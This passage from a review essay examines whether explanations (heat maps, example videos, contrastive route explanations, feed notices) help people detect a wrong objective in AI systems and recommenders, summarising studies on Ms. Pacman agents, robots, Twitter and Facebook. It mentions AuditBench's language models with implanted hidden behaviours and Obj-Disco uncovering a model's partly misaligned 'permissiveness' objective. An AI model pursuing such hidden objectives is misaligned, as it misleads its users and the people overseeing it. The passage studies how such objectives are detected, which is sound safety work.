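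A wrong objective is also easier to test for when the user already suspects it. A traveller who suspects that an assistant favours one hotel chain can ask for the same trip with different chains and compare the answers, while one with no suspicion has to choose from an unlimited number of possible questions.

### Information that people cannot use

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) accept that people struggle with these explanations but dispute that the explanations contain no information. They first question the measures, because in their test heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect maps scored 1.000. Scores from different kinds of explanation also can't be compared, because each kind uses its own similarity measure.

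Their alternative replaces the user with a program. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal classifiers on simple geometric shapes. A second program learned to tell the two groups apart from explanations of 70 classifiers in each, and they tested it on the remaining 30. Its accuracy is the divergence score, for which 50% is chance. Pure noise scored 51%. Real explanations did much better:

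| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With 3D shapes, the flaw was detectable from heat maps at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated category. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

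A map can contain evidence of a flaw that its reader cannot use. Suppose a flawed classifier's maps are always 3% fainter along the left edge. A program that has compared thousands of labelled maps can learn this pattern. A person with one classifier has no normal maps to compare, would probably not see a 3% difference, and would not know what it meant. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the explanation has high independent value and low behavioural value.

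The program also had an advantage because Cardozo and colleagues trained it separately for each signal, on explanations from classifiers with that same signal. It therefore learned to recognise a familiar flaw in new classifiers, which is closer to confirming a suspected flaw than to discovering an unknown one.

Automated investigators have trouble using such information too. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours and an AI agent that tries to uncover them. Some tools that did well in isolation did not improve the agent's results, and the agent performed best with tools that examine only a model's answers.

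### Flaws in plain view

Explanations do not necessarily help even professionals resist a flawed model. In a randomised JAMA study, clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, sometimes with advice from a biased AI model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Healthcare Dive reports that the biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that explanations recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Because accuracy reflects only whether clinicians resisted the model's advice, some may have noticed the problem but followed the advice anyway.

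More explanation can make a flaw harder to notice. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been. Eighty-three people reviewed eight candidates each. One group saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. All the information was true, but the researchers deliberately withheld how much each feature affected the prediction.

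People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and were more satisfied with the explanation. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group fully identified what the model used. The groups were small, and the study can't show how people would have done with a truthful list of important features. It does show that true details can make people less likely to suspect a problem that others suspected after seeing only eight predictions.

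### Newer models and automatic search

The networks in the 2020 and 2022 experiments are small by current standards, but later work has found similar problems. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added a cough to recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanation located the cough with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper concludes that the explanation would reveal the flaw to a user who did not know about it. This conclusion is probably too optimistic, because the user would still have to choose a recording with a cough in it, and the explanation for a normal classifier also gave the cough some weight.

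According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders show promise when a spurious feature is simple but often fail on data unlike the training set.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) calls it impractical to label every possible spurious feature in the web-scale data used to train large models on images and text. Several 2026 methods therefore search for possible spurious features automatically. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that a vision model relies on but that rarely accompany the object in unbiased data. It found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. *UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers on cases where a suspicious cue points to the wrong label. In these cases, as in screen two of the feed example, rival accounts of the system predict different choices.

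Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, compare the images that a model ranks highest for a query with the whole collection. One program captions every image and another extracts the things mentioned. If smiling people make up a larger share of the top results for "good" than of all the faces, the model associates smiling with goodness. The captions need not be accurate. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

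observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

so the direction comes out right whenever α is greater than β. When the team repeated a search for "person" on a second set of faces, 14 of 15 associations kept their direction.

A list like this could let users check possible problems without having to think of them first. It could also work for a video feed. If long videos with poor ratings made up 10% of what the feed could have shown someone and 40% of what it did show, the user would have reason to suspect that it favours viewing time over satisfaction. The comparison requires the full set of candidate videos, which the user never sees.

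## Experiments in which people judge an agent's goal

Researchers can test whether people recognize an AI system's objective by training an agent on a reward function they chose, showing people an explanation of its behaviour and asking what the agent is trying to achieve. The researchers know the right answer because they set the reward. These experiments give more direct evidence than tests with a flawed image classifier, since the agents differ in what they pursue and not only in which details they rely on.

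### Four goals in one maze

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used the arcade game Ms. Pacman. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) The player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward function:

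| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step without losing a life |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

A human player might have any of the first three goals. Towers and colleagues included "lose a life" to see whether people could recognize a goal that makes no sense to a human player. Of the four goals, "lose a life" is the closest to a wrong objective, because an agent that pursues it well is skillfully doing something no player wants.

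One hundred people recruited online answered four questions with each of four types of explanation, so each type received 400 answers. In each question, they saw a moment from a game with one explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. People who guessed would get 25% of answers right on average, and about 5 in 100 of them would get at least three of the four questions for a given type right.

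| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example video | What the agent did from a similar position during training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Predicted rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | A heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 5 |

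Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only with the videos, and even then nearly half of their answers were wrong. The best participant identified the goal in 9 of 16 questions across the four types.

The videos and the predicted rewards cover a stretch of time, while the other two explanations each cover a single move. A single move usually fits several goals. For example, turning left might take the agent towards a dot and away from a ghost. A video contains many moves, so it is more likely to include one that fits one goal but not another.

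The experiment can't show how much the choice of video mattered, because any video of past behaviour shows how the agent acts, and no group watched ordinary footage for comparison. Towers and colleagues also report that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly. Clearer instructions and better-trained agents might raise all four scores.

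### Systematic misreadings

When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. They usually mistook the agent that hunted pills and ghosts for one that was trying to survive, and vice versa. They usually thought that the agent that ate dots was hunting pills and ghosts, and that the agent that was trying to lose a life was eating dots. This pattern suggests that the maps misled people, because answers should have been scattered if the maps were only uninformative.

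Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if the viewer associates the same features with each goal as the network does. An agent that flees ghosts and an agent that chases them both need information about where the ghosts are, so a map that highlights a ghost is compatible with either goal. But a viewer may assume that the agent is pursuing whatever the map highlights. The explanation "Because you watch cooking" can lead users to make the same mistake.

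The videos also misled people when two goals produced similar play. For the agent that ate dots, 46 answers named pills and ghosts and only 41 named dots. An agent on its way to a pill eats the dots in its path, so a short clip may look much the same for both goals.

People had trouble with "lose a life" partly, it seems, because they expected the agent to behave sensibly. When they read only a description of the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times in 400 answers, although each goal was correct equally often. This habit made the descriptions look informative when the goal was survival, because 46.5% of those answers were right. But people also chose "survive" on about 32% of the questions where it was wrong (calculated from the published totals). Towers and colleagues suspect that participants preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots,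 but say this needs further research.

With the videos, participants correctly identified the agent's goal of losing a life in 45 answers, but named pills and ghosts in 28 and survival in 21. Someone who saw the agent run into a ghost may have thought it was hunting, or that it was trying to survive but played badly. The second interpretation is an example of the unknown planner problem, because observers who don't know how skilled an agent is can mistake a deliberate death for a failed attempt to survive.

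With predicted rewards, participants answered correctly 50.5% of the time when the goal was "lose a life" but scored near chance on the other three goals. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign. To tell the others apart, they had to match patterns of positive rewards to goals. The minus sign helped because participants already had descriptions of the possible goals. A user who saw a falling number in a commercial system would still have to find out what it measured.

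### Confidence and accuracy

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. For the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% when people felt unconfident to 60.3% when they felt very confident. For the next-action descriptions, only 20.8% of the 48 most confident answers were right. For the saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and about 24% of those 188 were right, no better than guessing.

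Participants also rated how well each type of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. Videos averaged 3.56 out of 5 and next-action descriptions 3.50, although participants' accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. Predicted rewards ranked second for accuracy but last for confidence, ease and understanding. A company that chose explanations by how well users said they understood them might therefore keep next-action descriptions and drop predicted rewards, even though predicted rewards led to more correct answers.

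Towers and colleagues cite two 2023 experiments with similar results. Septon and colleagues asked people which of two agents they preferred, and Huber and colleagues asked which sources of reward mattered most to an agent. In both experiments, people performed poorly but felt confident.

When people saw only the agent's next action, they spent longer on correct answers than on wrong ones, perhaps because they were imagining how the action could serve each goal. With the other three explanations, they spent about the same time on both.

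### Checking a plan against known preferences

Users don't always need to name an objective. They may only need to know whether a system's choice is the one they would have made with the same options, which is the question in Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent choosing one action after another.) Their robot delivers packages in a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. It chooses the route with the lowest total cost:

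cost = k₁ × travel time + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

The positive weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the robot's priorities. The robot has the wrong objective for a user if its weights lead it to choose a route that the user would reject under their own weights.

To explain a route, a program looks for alternatives that do better on one concern, leaving out any route that another matches or beats on every concern. It then fills in a template with the alternative route, what would get better or worse, and by how much. The template ends with a statement that the gain is not worth the loss. With two figures from the paper, an explanation might read: "This other route would save 5 minutes, but the expected number of collisions would rise by 0.4. I rejected it because the time saved does not justify the added risk." A map shows the alternative.

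An explanation like this limits what the robot's weights can be. If 5 minutes are worth less to the robot than 0.4 of a collision, it must count one collision as worse than 12.5 minutes of delay. A user who would accept a collision to save 5 minutes can see that the robot has different priorities. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that comparing two routes with nearly the same consequences may not help people understand the trade-off, and their method can require the alternative to offer a minimum improvement.

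In the experiment, 99 people each received a cost profile that told them what to care about by putting dollar prices on travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, for example $1 for each second of travel. Participants then judged whether each of three robot routes was the best option under their profile. Half of the routes in the study were, and the rest were best under a different, randomly chosen set of weights. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of the 99 also saw contrastive explanations with one to three alternatives.

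The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The statistical model behind the figure is:

log-odds of a correct answer = 0.75 + 1.34 × E − 1.01 × M

E is 1 if the person saw explanations and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the route did not fit the profile and 0 if it did. If x is the log-odds, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The following probabilities are calculated from the published coefficients, for a typical participant and a question of typical difficulty:

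| Correct judgement | Without contrastive explanation | With contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a route that fits | 68% | 89% |
| Rejecting a route that does not fit | 44% | 75% |

Without the explanations, a typical participant would miss more than half of the misaligned routes, even though they knew exactly what objective the agent was supposed to pursue. Knowing how well one route meets that objective doesn't show whether a better route exists, and finding a better one on a map with obstacles and private areas is hard.

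The explanations also helped people object to the right routes. People objected to an estimated 44% of misaligned routes without the explanations and 75% with them, while their objections to aligned routes fell from 32% to 11%. If one route in ten were misaligned, about 13% of people's objections would be justified without the explanations and 43% with them. These estimates assume that the explanations multiply the odds of a correct judgment by the same factor for both kinds of route. Sukkerd and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference between the two.

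Participants who saw explanations were also more confident, by 0.42 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Confidence was about the same for misaligned and aligned routes, so those who accepted a bad route had little sense that they might be wrong.

The conditions of this experiment were unusually favourable. Participants had exact prices for time, collisions and intrusion, while real users often don't know how much of one thing they would give up for another. The explanations were truthful and offered the most relevant alternatives, but a provider with something to hide could leave those out. Participants could also add up the dollar cost of an alternative and see that it was cheaper without thinking about the robot's priorities. Since they judged only the route, the results show whether they noticed a mismatch, not whether they could name the objective behind it.

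Under those conditions, this is the strongest evidence here that an explanation can help ordinary people notice a wrong objective. It also fits the theory that an explanation should show what the system gave up as well as what it chose.

### Which examples to show

Example videos did best in the Ms. Pacman experiment, but other studies have found that examples can be useless or confusing. Whether examples help seems to depend on how researchers choose them.

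In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) use examples to illustrate the objectives of language models. Their software, Obj-Disco, is designed to identify which qualities a model's training has rewarded by comparing answers from versions of the model saved at successive stages of training. A second language model proposes objectives that could explain the changes, such as giving longer answers, and the software keeps those that best predict the reward. For each objective, it then selects examples that show the change clearly and cover a range of topics.

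Twenty people made 400 judgements in a test of these examples. For each judgement, they saw four prompts with the answers from successive stages of training, and chose which of four descriptions best fitted the change. The selected examples helped modestly. People were right 39.9% of the time with them, compared with 25.5% with random examples, which is about the 25% expected by chance.

Picking the correct description out of four was harder than it sounds. A language model wrote the three wrong descriptions after reading the same examples, so some of them may have described real changes in the answers. People may also disagree about what counts as serving an objective even when they know its name. In a separate check, 15 people scored answers against stated objectives, and their scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the software's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

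A wrong objective can also be a small part of a mixture of objectives. Chen and colleagues used Obj-Disco to analyse a model trained with a reward meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to length and 0.08 to "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Someone reading a few ordinary answers from such a model would mostly see helpful detail. To find the unwanted part, they would need examples where it affects the answer. Obj-Disco selects such examples from versions of the model saved during training, which users of a closed model don't have.

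*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of choosing an example. The researchers trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at rows of descending aliens, but hid the part of the screen containing the ship from one of them. The two agents got almost the same scores, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching.

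Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered again. Each explanation showed the original screen beside another on which the agent would have acted differently, with the changes highlighted.

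Half of the participants saw counterfactual states, which are artificial images that differ from the original as little as possible. The others saw the closest match a program found among 25 million real game frames.

| Second screen | Chose the flawed agent: before | After | Also named the flaw: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, minimally changed | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Closest real frame | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

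Someone guessing at random would choose the flawed agent and name its flaw 12.5% of the time. The fall from 63% to 47% isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the real frames made people worse, but the frames did not make people better at choosing the agent.

A real frame could differ from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as added or missing aliens. In one case, the matching frame for the flawed agent showed the ship in a new place, which hid the fault. The artificial images changed less, and for the flawed agent they never moved the ship. Over ten examples, an attentive viewer could notice that the ship's position made no difference to that agent. Perfect realism was less important, since people rated the artificial images 4.0 out of 6 for realism and the real ones 5.0.

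All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those in the group whose accuracy fell. This is another reason not to judge explanations by whether people like them.

The artificial images may not account for all of the improvement. Before answering the second time, participants saw a chart of the objects they had said each agent was attending to, and several said that the chart had influenced them. The agent was also still playing for points, so its flaw was in its perception rather than in its objective. To expose a wrong objective in the same way, an explanation would have to alter something the objective depends on. For a sponsored hotel assistant, that could mean changing the sponsor's fee while keeping the hotel's price, location and ratings the same.

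Huang and colleagues selected informative examples of a self-driving car in traffic, then tested whether they helped people anticipate how the car would drive in new situations. Selecting examples with one model of people's imprecise reasoning worked significantly better than assuming that people reason perfectly. The other models of imprecise reasoning did about as well as assuming perfect reasoning. People did best when the examples also covered every strategy the car might adopt. Someone who only sees the car cut in front of others may expect it to always do so, though it will brake and merge behind when the gap is too small.

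This finding suggests that people need to see contrasting cases, even though an ideal reasoner choosing between two known objectives may need only one telling case, such as screen two of the feed example. A user might have to see both a screen where the feed gave up satisfaction to gain minutes and one where it didn't because the loss of satisfaction was too large.

### Failures that come from somewhere else

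When an agent produces a bad result, the user has to decide whether a wrong objective caused it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) studied failures caused by changes in the agents' surroundings rather than a wrong objective. The agents learned to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world, following invented recipes with ingredients such as lava. Once the agents were trained, the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object, so the surroundings no longer matched what the agents had learned.

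Seventy people watched recordings of four failures by AI agents and looked at snapshots from each. For 37 of the participants, every snapshot came with a generated image of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the correct action. The agents had a world model, a network that learns to predict how actions change the environment. To make the images, the researchers trained a second network alongside it on the same experience in reverse order, so that it learned to reconstruct the situation that should have come before a given action. Participants described the cause of a failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

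| What had changed | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People found it hardest to identify the cause when the missing object had nothing to do with the recipe. Without the images, only one person in 33 succeeded. People may have looked first for things that should matter for making coffee, just as the Ms. Pacman participants favoured goals a player might have.

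None of these agents had a wrong objective, so the experiment can't show that the images would help people notice one. The images might help people avoid false alarms, because someone who sees that the agent expected to find a cow in a certain place has less reason to think it had a goal other than making coffee. To test this, researchers would need to ask people to distinguish agents whose surroundings had changed from agents trained on the wrong reward.

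The generated images also raised participants' trust and satisfaction, which would be a drawback if an agent did have the wrong objective.

### Naming what the agent values

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes showing people the reward function directly from illustrating it through the agent's behaviour. The direct approach gives the most complete information, but there may be too many features to think about at once, and the features in a neural network may mean nothing to a person. Even someone who understands every weight may be unable to work out what the agent will do.

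A designer can shorten the list to the most important features or combine several features into a familiar concept. Both make the explanation easier to read, but a short list could omit the one feature the user would object to. For the language model that Chen and colleagues analysed, a list of the two largest weights would have left out permissiveness about illegal acts.

Sanneman and Shah expected direct explanations to work better in simple settings and behavioural ones in complex settings. They proposed an experiment comparing six types of explanation in four settings, from a small grid to a task in which people also have to monitor a second robot. They predicted that people with another task to do would understand the reward less well under either approach. People who use recommenders and assistants are usually doing something else as well.

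*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a narrower kind of direct explanation. A robot arm carries a mug across a table and learns its reward function from human demonstrations. It should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. If the demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances, the robot can't determine whether people were indifferent to the laptop or were concentrating on something else. The reward it learns may then leave out something that matters to them.

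Twelve people each gave the robot further demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for more. In another, it first carried the mug the way it had learned, so people could see what was wrong. In the third, it said what it was uncertain about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

When the robot named the consideration, people overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. After watching the robot move, they often misidentified what was missing from its objective, even though they had known all four considerations from the start and were reminded of them before each condition.

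It is less clear whether naming the consideration improved what the robot learned. In the main analysis, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalized scale after the explanation, and worsened by 0.018 after the simple request and 0.016 after the demonstration. But the learning program used a different method in the explanation condition, where it treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named consideration. When the researchers used this method in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without it, the reward worsened by 0.017 in the explanation condition too.

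The explanation always identified the right consideration, because the researchers had decided which one to leave underspecified. Outside the laboratory, the program would have to infer which one was underspecified, and it could name the wrong one. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot move and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked seeing the movement said the robot's path made its flaws easier to identify, although people often identified the wrong flaw in that condition.

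### Choosing from a list

These experiments differ too much in difficulty for their scores to be ranked. The following table compares how much the questions themselves helped participants. The figures for Sukkerd and colleagues are calculated averages across the aligned and misaligned routes.

| Study | What people had to decide | Guessing | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
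| Towers and colleagues | Which of four goals an agent has | 25% | Not tested | 53% (videos) |
| Chen and colleagues | Which of four objectives fits the examples | 25% | 25.5% (random examples) | 39.9% |
| Sukkerd and colleagues | Whether a route is the best one | 50% | 56% | 82% |
| Olson and colleagues | Which of two agents is flawed | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| Singh and colleagues | Which object caused a failure, and how | 6% | 26.5% | 64.9% |

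In each experiment, people knew what kind of answer to look for. Most could choose from a list that included the correct answer, and participants in the Space Invaders study knew that exactly one of the two agents had a fault. Huang and colleagues assumed that people know which features the car's objective includes and need to learn only their weights. A person using a chat assistant has no such list and may not be wondering about the assistant's objective.

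Listing the possible goals makes a wrong one easier to detect. The Ms. Pacman participants could match a minus sign to "lose a life" because it was one of four goals shown on the screen. Without the list, they would first have had to imagine that someone had trained an agent to die. People who are reluctant to choose such a goal from a list are unlikely to think of it unprompted.

Sanneman and Shah offer a way to measure how much the list helps. In their free-response test, people describe in their own words what the agent values and which things it values more. In their selection test, people choose from a list that includes features the agent doesn't use. Both tests have the same score:

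score = number of items in both the person's answer and the truth ÷ number of items in either

Suppose a feed's objective rewards minutes watched and satisfaction, with more weight on minutes. The correct answer has three items, the two features and their order. A user who answers minutes and novelty, with more weight on minutes, also gives three items. Only "minutes" appears in both sets, which together contain five different items, so the score is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If the same user scored 1 when choosing from a list, the explanation would have helped them recognize the objective but not name it without a list.

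Sanneman and Shah's other two tests are based on behaviour. In one, people choose which of several runs the agent would prefer. In the other, they demonstrate the best run and lose marks for any reward they fail to collect. Someone who does well on these tests could anticipate the agent's choices but might not be able to put its objective into words, and so might struggle to report what was wrong with it.

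Software also has trouble finding objectives that aren't on its list. Chen and colleagues ran their analysis of the helpfulness reward 34 times and counted how often it found a misaligned objective. It did so in 23.5% of runs with a preset list of three candidate objectives and in 44.1% with a list of fifteen. Open-ended search succeeded in 58.8%, though its advantage over the longer list was not statistically significant. A language model that read a random sample of answers and proposed objectives never found a misaligned one.

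A better test of what users could do would ask the open question before the list question and include agents whose objective is exactly what the participant wants. Some people would then suspect a sound agent, which was impossible in the Ms. Pacman experiment because "nothing is wrong" was not an available answer. Sukkerd and colleagues did include sound plans, but they told participants precisely what to check. These experiments did not measure how often an explanation leads people to suspect a bad objective without being prompted, or how often it leads them to suspect a good one.

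## Explanations on social media feeds: user experiments and platform audits

Social media companies already show explanations to many people, mostly as short notices about why a post or an advertisement appeared. These notices are harder to study than explanations of a maze game because outside researchers did not set the feed's objective, so they can't judge whether a user has identified it correctly. Some researchers therefore ask users what they want and compare the answers with what the feed shows. Others set up their own accounts or buy advertisements, so that they know at least part of what a truthful explanation would contain.

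### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each user's personalised timeline, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

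The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological timeline did. The survey answers were much less favourable to the algorithm. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers varied.

| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones |
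|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Author is hostile to a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |

The design accounts for two reasons a feed might be angry even if Twitter's ranking serves the user well. The user may follow angry accounts, so the researchers compared the feed with the chronological timeline. The user may also prefer the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow, so the researchers asked about each tweet separately.

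A single user would hardly notice differences of this size. If the answers followed a bell curve, an average user who compared one political tweet from each timeline would prefer the chronological one about 55% of the time, against 50% if the algorithm made no difference. The user would need to compare several hundred such pairs to be reasonably sure of the pattern.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference would therefore serve users' wishes better, but it might also show them less from people they disagree with. The participants were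 younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured each feed at only one moment.

### Teaching people how the News Feed works

In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) ran an online experiment in which they explained Facebook's News Feed algorithm in several ways and measured participants' beliefs and judgements about it. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the system works. The explanations also helped them judge whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw, but were less useful for judging whether its output was correct or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

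The difference may come from how general the explanations were. *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) describes them as a general account of how the News Feed works. Such an account can tell people that their clicks affect what the algorithm shows and that it leaves out some of their friends' posts, so they are less likely to assume a friend has stopped posting. But it doesn't help much with a particular screen. If a user finds a cousin's wedding photographs below a stranger's argument about parking, knowing that Facebook ranks posts by past activity doesn't tell them whether the algorithm made a mistake or correctly predicted that they would read the argument.

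Whether a ranking is correct also depends on the feed's objective. The same ranking can be right for a feed that maximizes reading time and wrong for one that maximizes satisfaction. People who don't know a feed's objective therefore can't judge whether its output is correct. Unsurprisingly, the explanations helped least with this question.

The finding about bias is more encouraging, since users who decide that a feed is biased have noticed a possible problem. How accurate those decisions were is hard to tell, because the experiment concerned a real feed and nobody outside Facebook had the information needed to distinguish correct judgments from false alarms.

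*Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* argues that more detail, such as a chart of a model's parameters, would help users detect biased models and question odd outputs. In the experiments with flawed classifiers, however, people often overlooked a flaw that an explanation showed them, which gives reason to doubt this claim.

Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) said they wanted explanations to include the aim and objective of the content, and thought laypeople might not understand technical explanations. The aim of a post or an advertisement isn't the same as the objective of the feed that selected it, but explaining that aim comes closer to a goal-level explanation than listing past clicks does.

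Interview participants also became more concerned when a recommendation was unfamiliar or didn't match their expectations, which suggests that this is when people look for an explanation. One person described browsing a subject on YouTube and seeing advertisements about it the next day. But a feed can pursue the wrong objective without surprising anyone. Someone who likes cooking videos and is still watching them at two in the morning has seen nothing unfamiliar, and so has little reason to look for an explanation.

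Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, asked 120 participants to rate explanations in scenarios based on the notices that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X use. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the companies fully disclose how their algorithms work.

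### Facebook's reasons for advertisements

Ratings don't show whether a notice is true. To test Facebook's notices, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought ads on the site and checked how the company explained them (*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, 2018).

Facebook had introduced a "Why am I seeing this?" button on each advertisement. According to the paper, three processes determine which advertisements a person sees. Facebook first infers the person's attributes, such as an interest in electronic music. Advertisers then choose the attributes of the people they want to reach. Finally, Facebook runs an auction among the advertisers competing for that person's attention. The button opened a notice about the second process, the advertiser's choice of audience.

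The researchers recruited 35 colleagues and relatives, whose browsers collected 26,173 advertisements with their explanations. They also targeted these participants with 135 campaigns of their own, which used bland advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one participant, producing 254 explanations. The researchers could check each of these explanations against the targeting they had chosen.

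The explanations were incomplete. In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three particular attributes at once, and Facebook never showed more than one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook showed the more common one in all 52 explanations from the 23 campaigns that tested this. For example, an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) came with an explanation that mentioned only video games.

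Andreou and colleagues point out that a dishonest advertiser could exploit this pattern. For example, a hypothetical lender might target people interested in both football and debt relief. The notice would truthfully mention football but leave out debt relief, the one interest that might make the reader suspicious.

Some explanations were also misleading. Most explanations had a second part, which said there "may be other reasons" and then gave an age range, a gender and a location. Facebook sometimes listed something there that the researchers had never selected. They classed such explanations as misleading and reserved "incorrect" for those that flatly asserted a false reason.

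The researchers couldn't estimate what share of all explanations are false, because they could see the notices on other companies' advertisements but not the targeting behind them, and their sample wasn't representative. They note, however, that a single counterexample is enough to show that the explanations can fail.

Andreou and colleagues sorted the notices into ten types. All ten concerned the people the advertiser wanted to reach, such as speakers of a language, people who liked a page, or people who resembled existing customers, and none stated an objective. The most common type, with 4,621 examples, cited an interest.

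Yet when advertisers set up a campaign, they enter a bid and choose an objective for Facebook to optimize. "Reach" shows the advertisement to as many people as possible, while "Conversions" favours people who are likely to do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. None of the ten types included this choice. Someone could learn that a slimming company wanted people interested in fitness, but not that Facebook had picked them from that group as a likely buyer.

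Leaving out the auction makes practical sense because its result depends on every competing advertiser and every available user, and Andreou and colleagues warn that a full account of the process would overwhelm people. But the advertiser selects the campaign objective from a menu, so Facebook could add it to the notice in a few words.

### TikTok's reasons for videos

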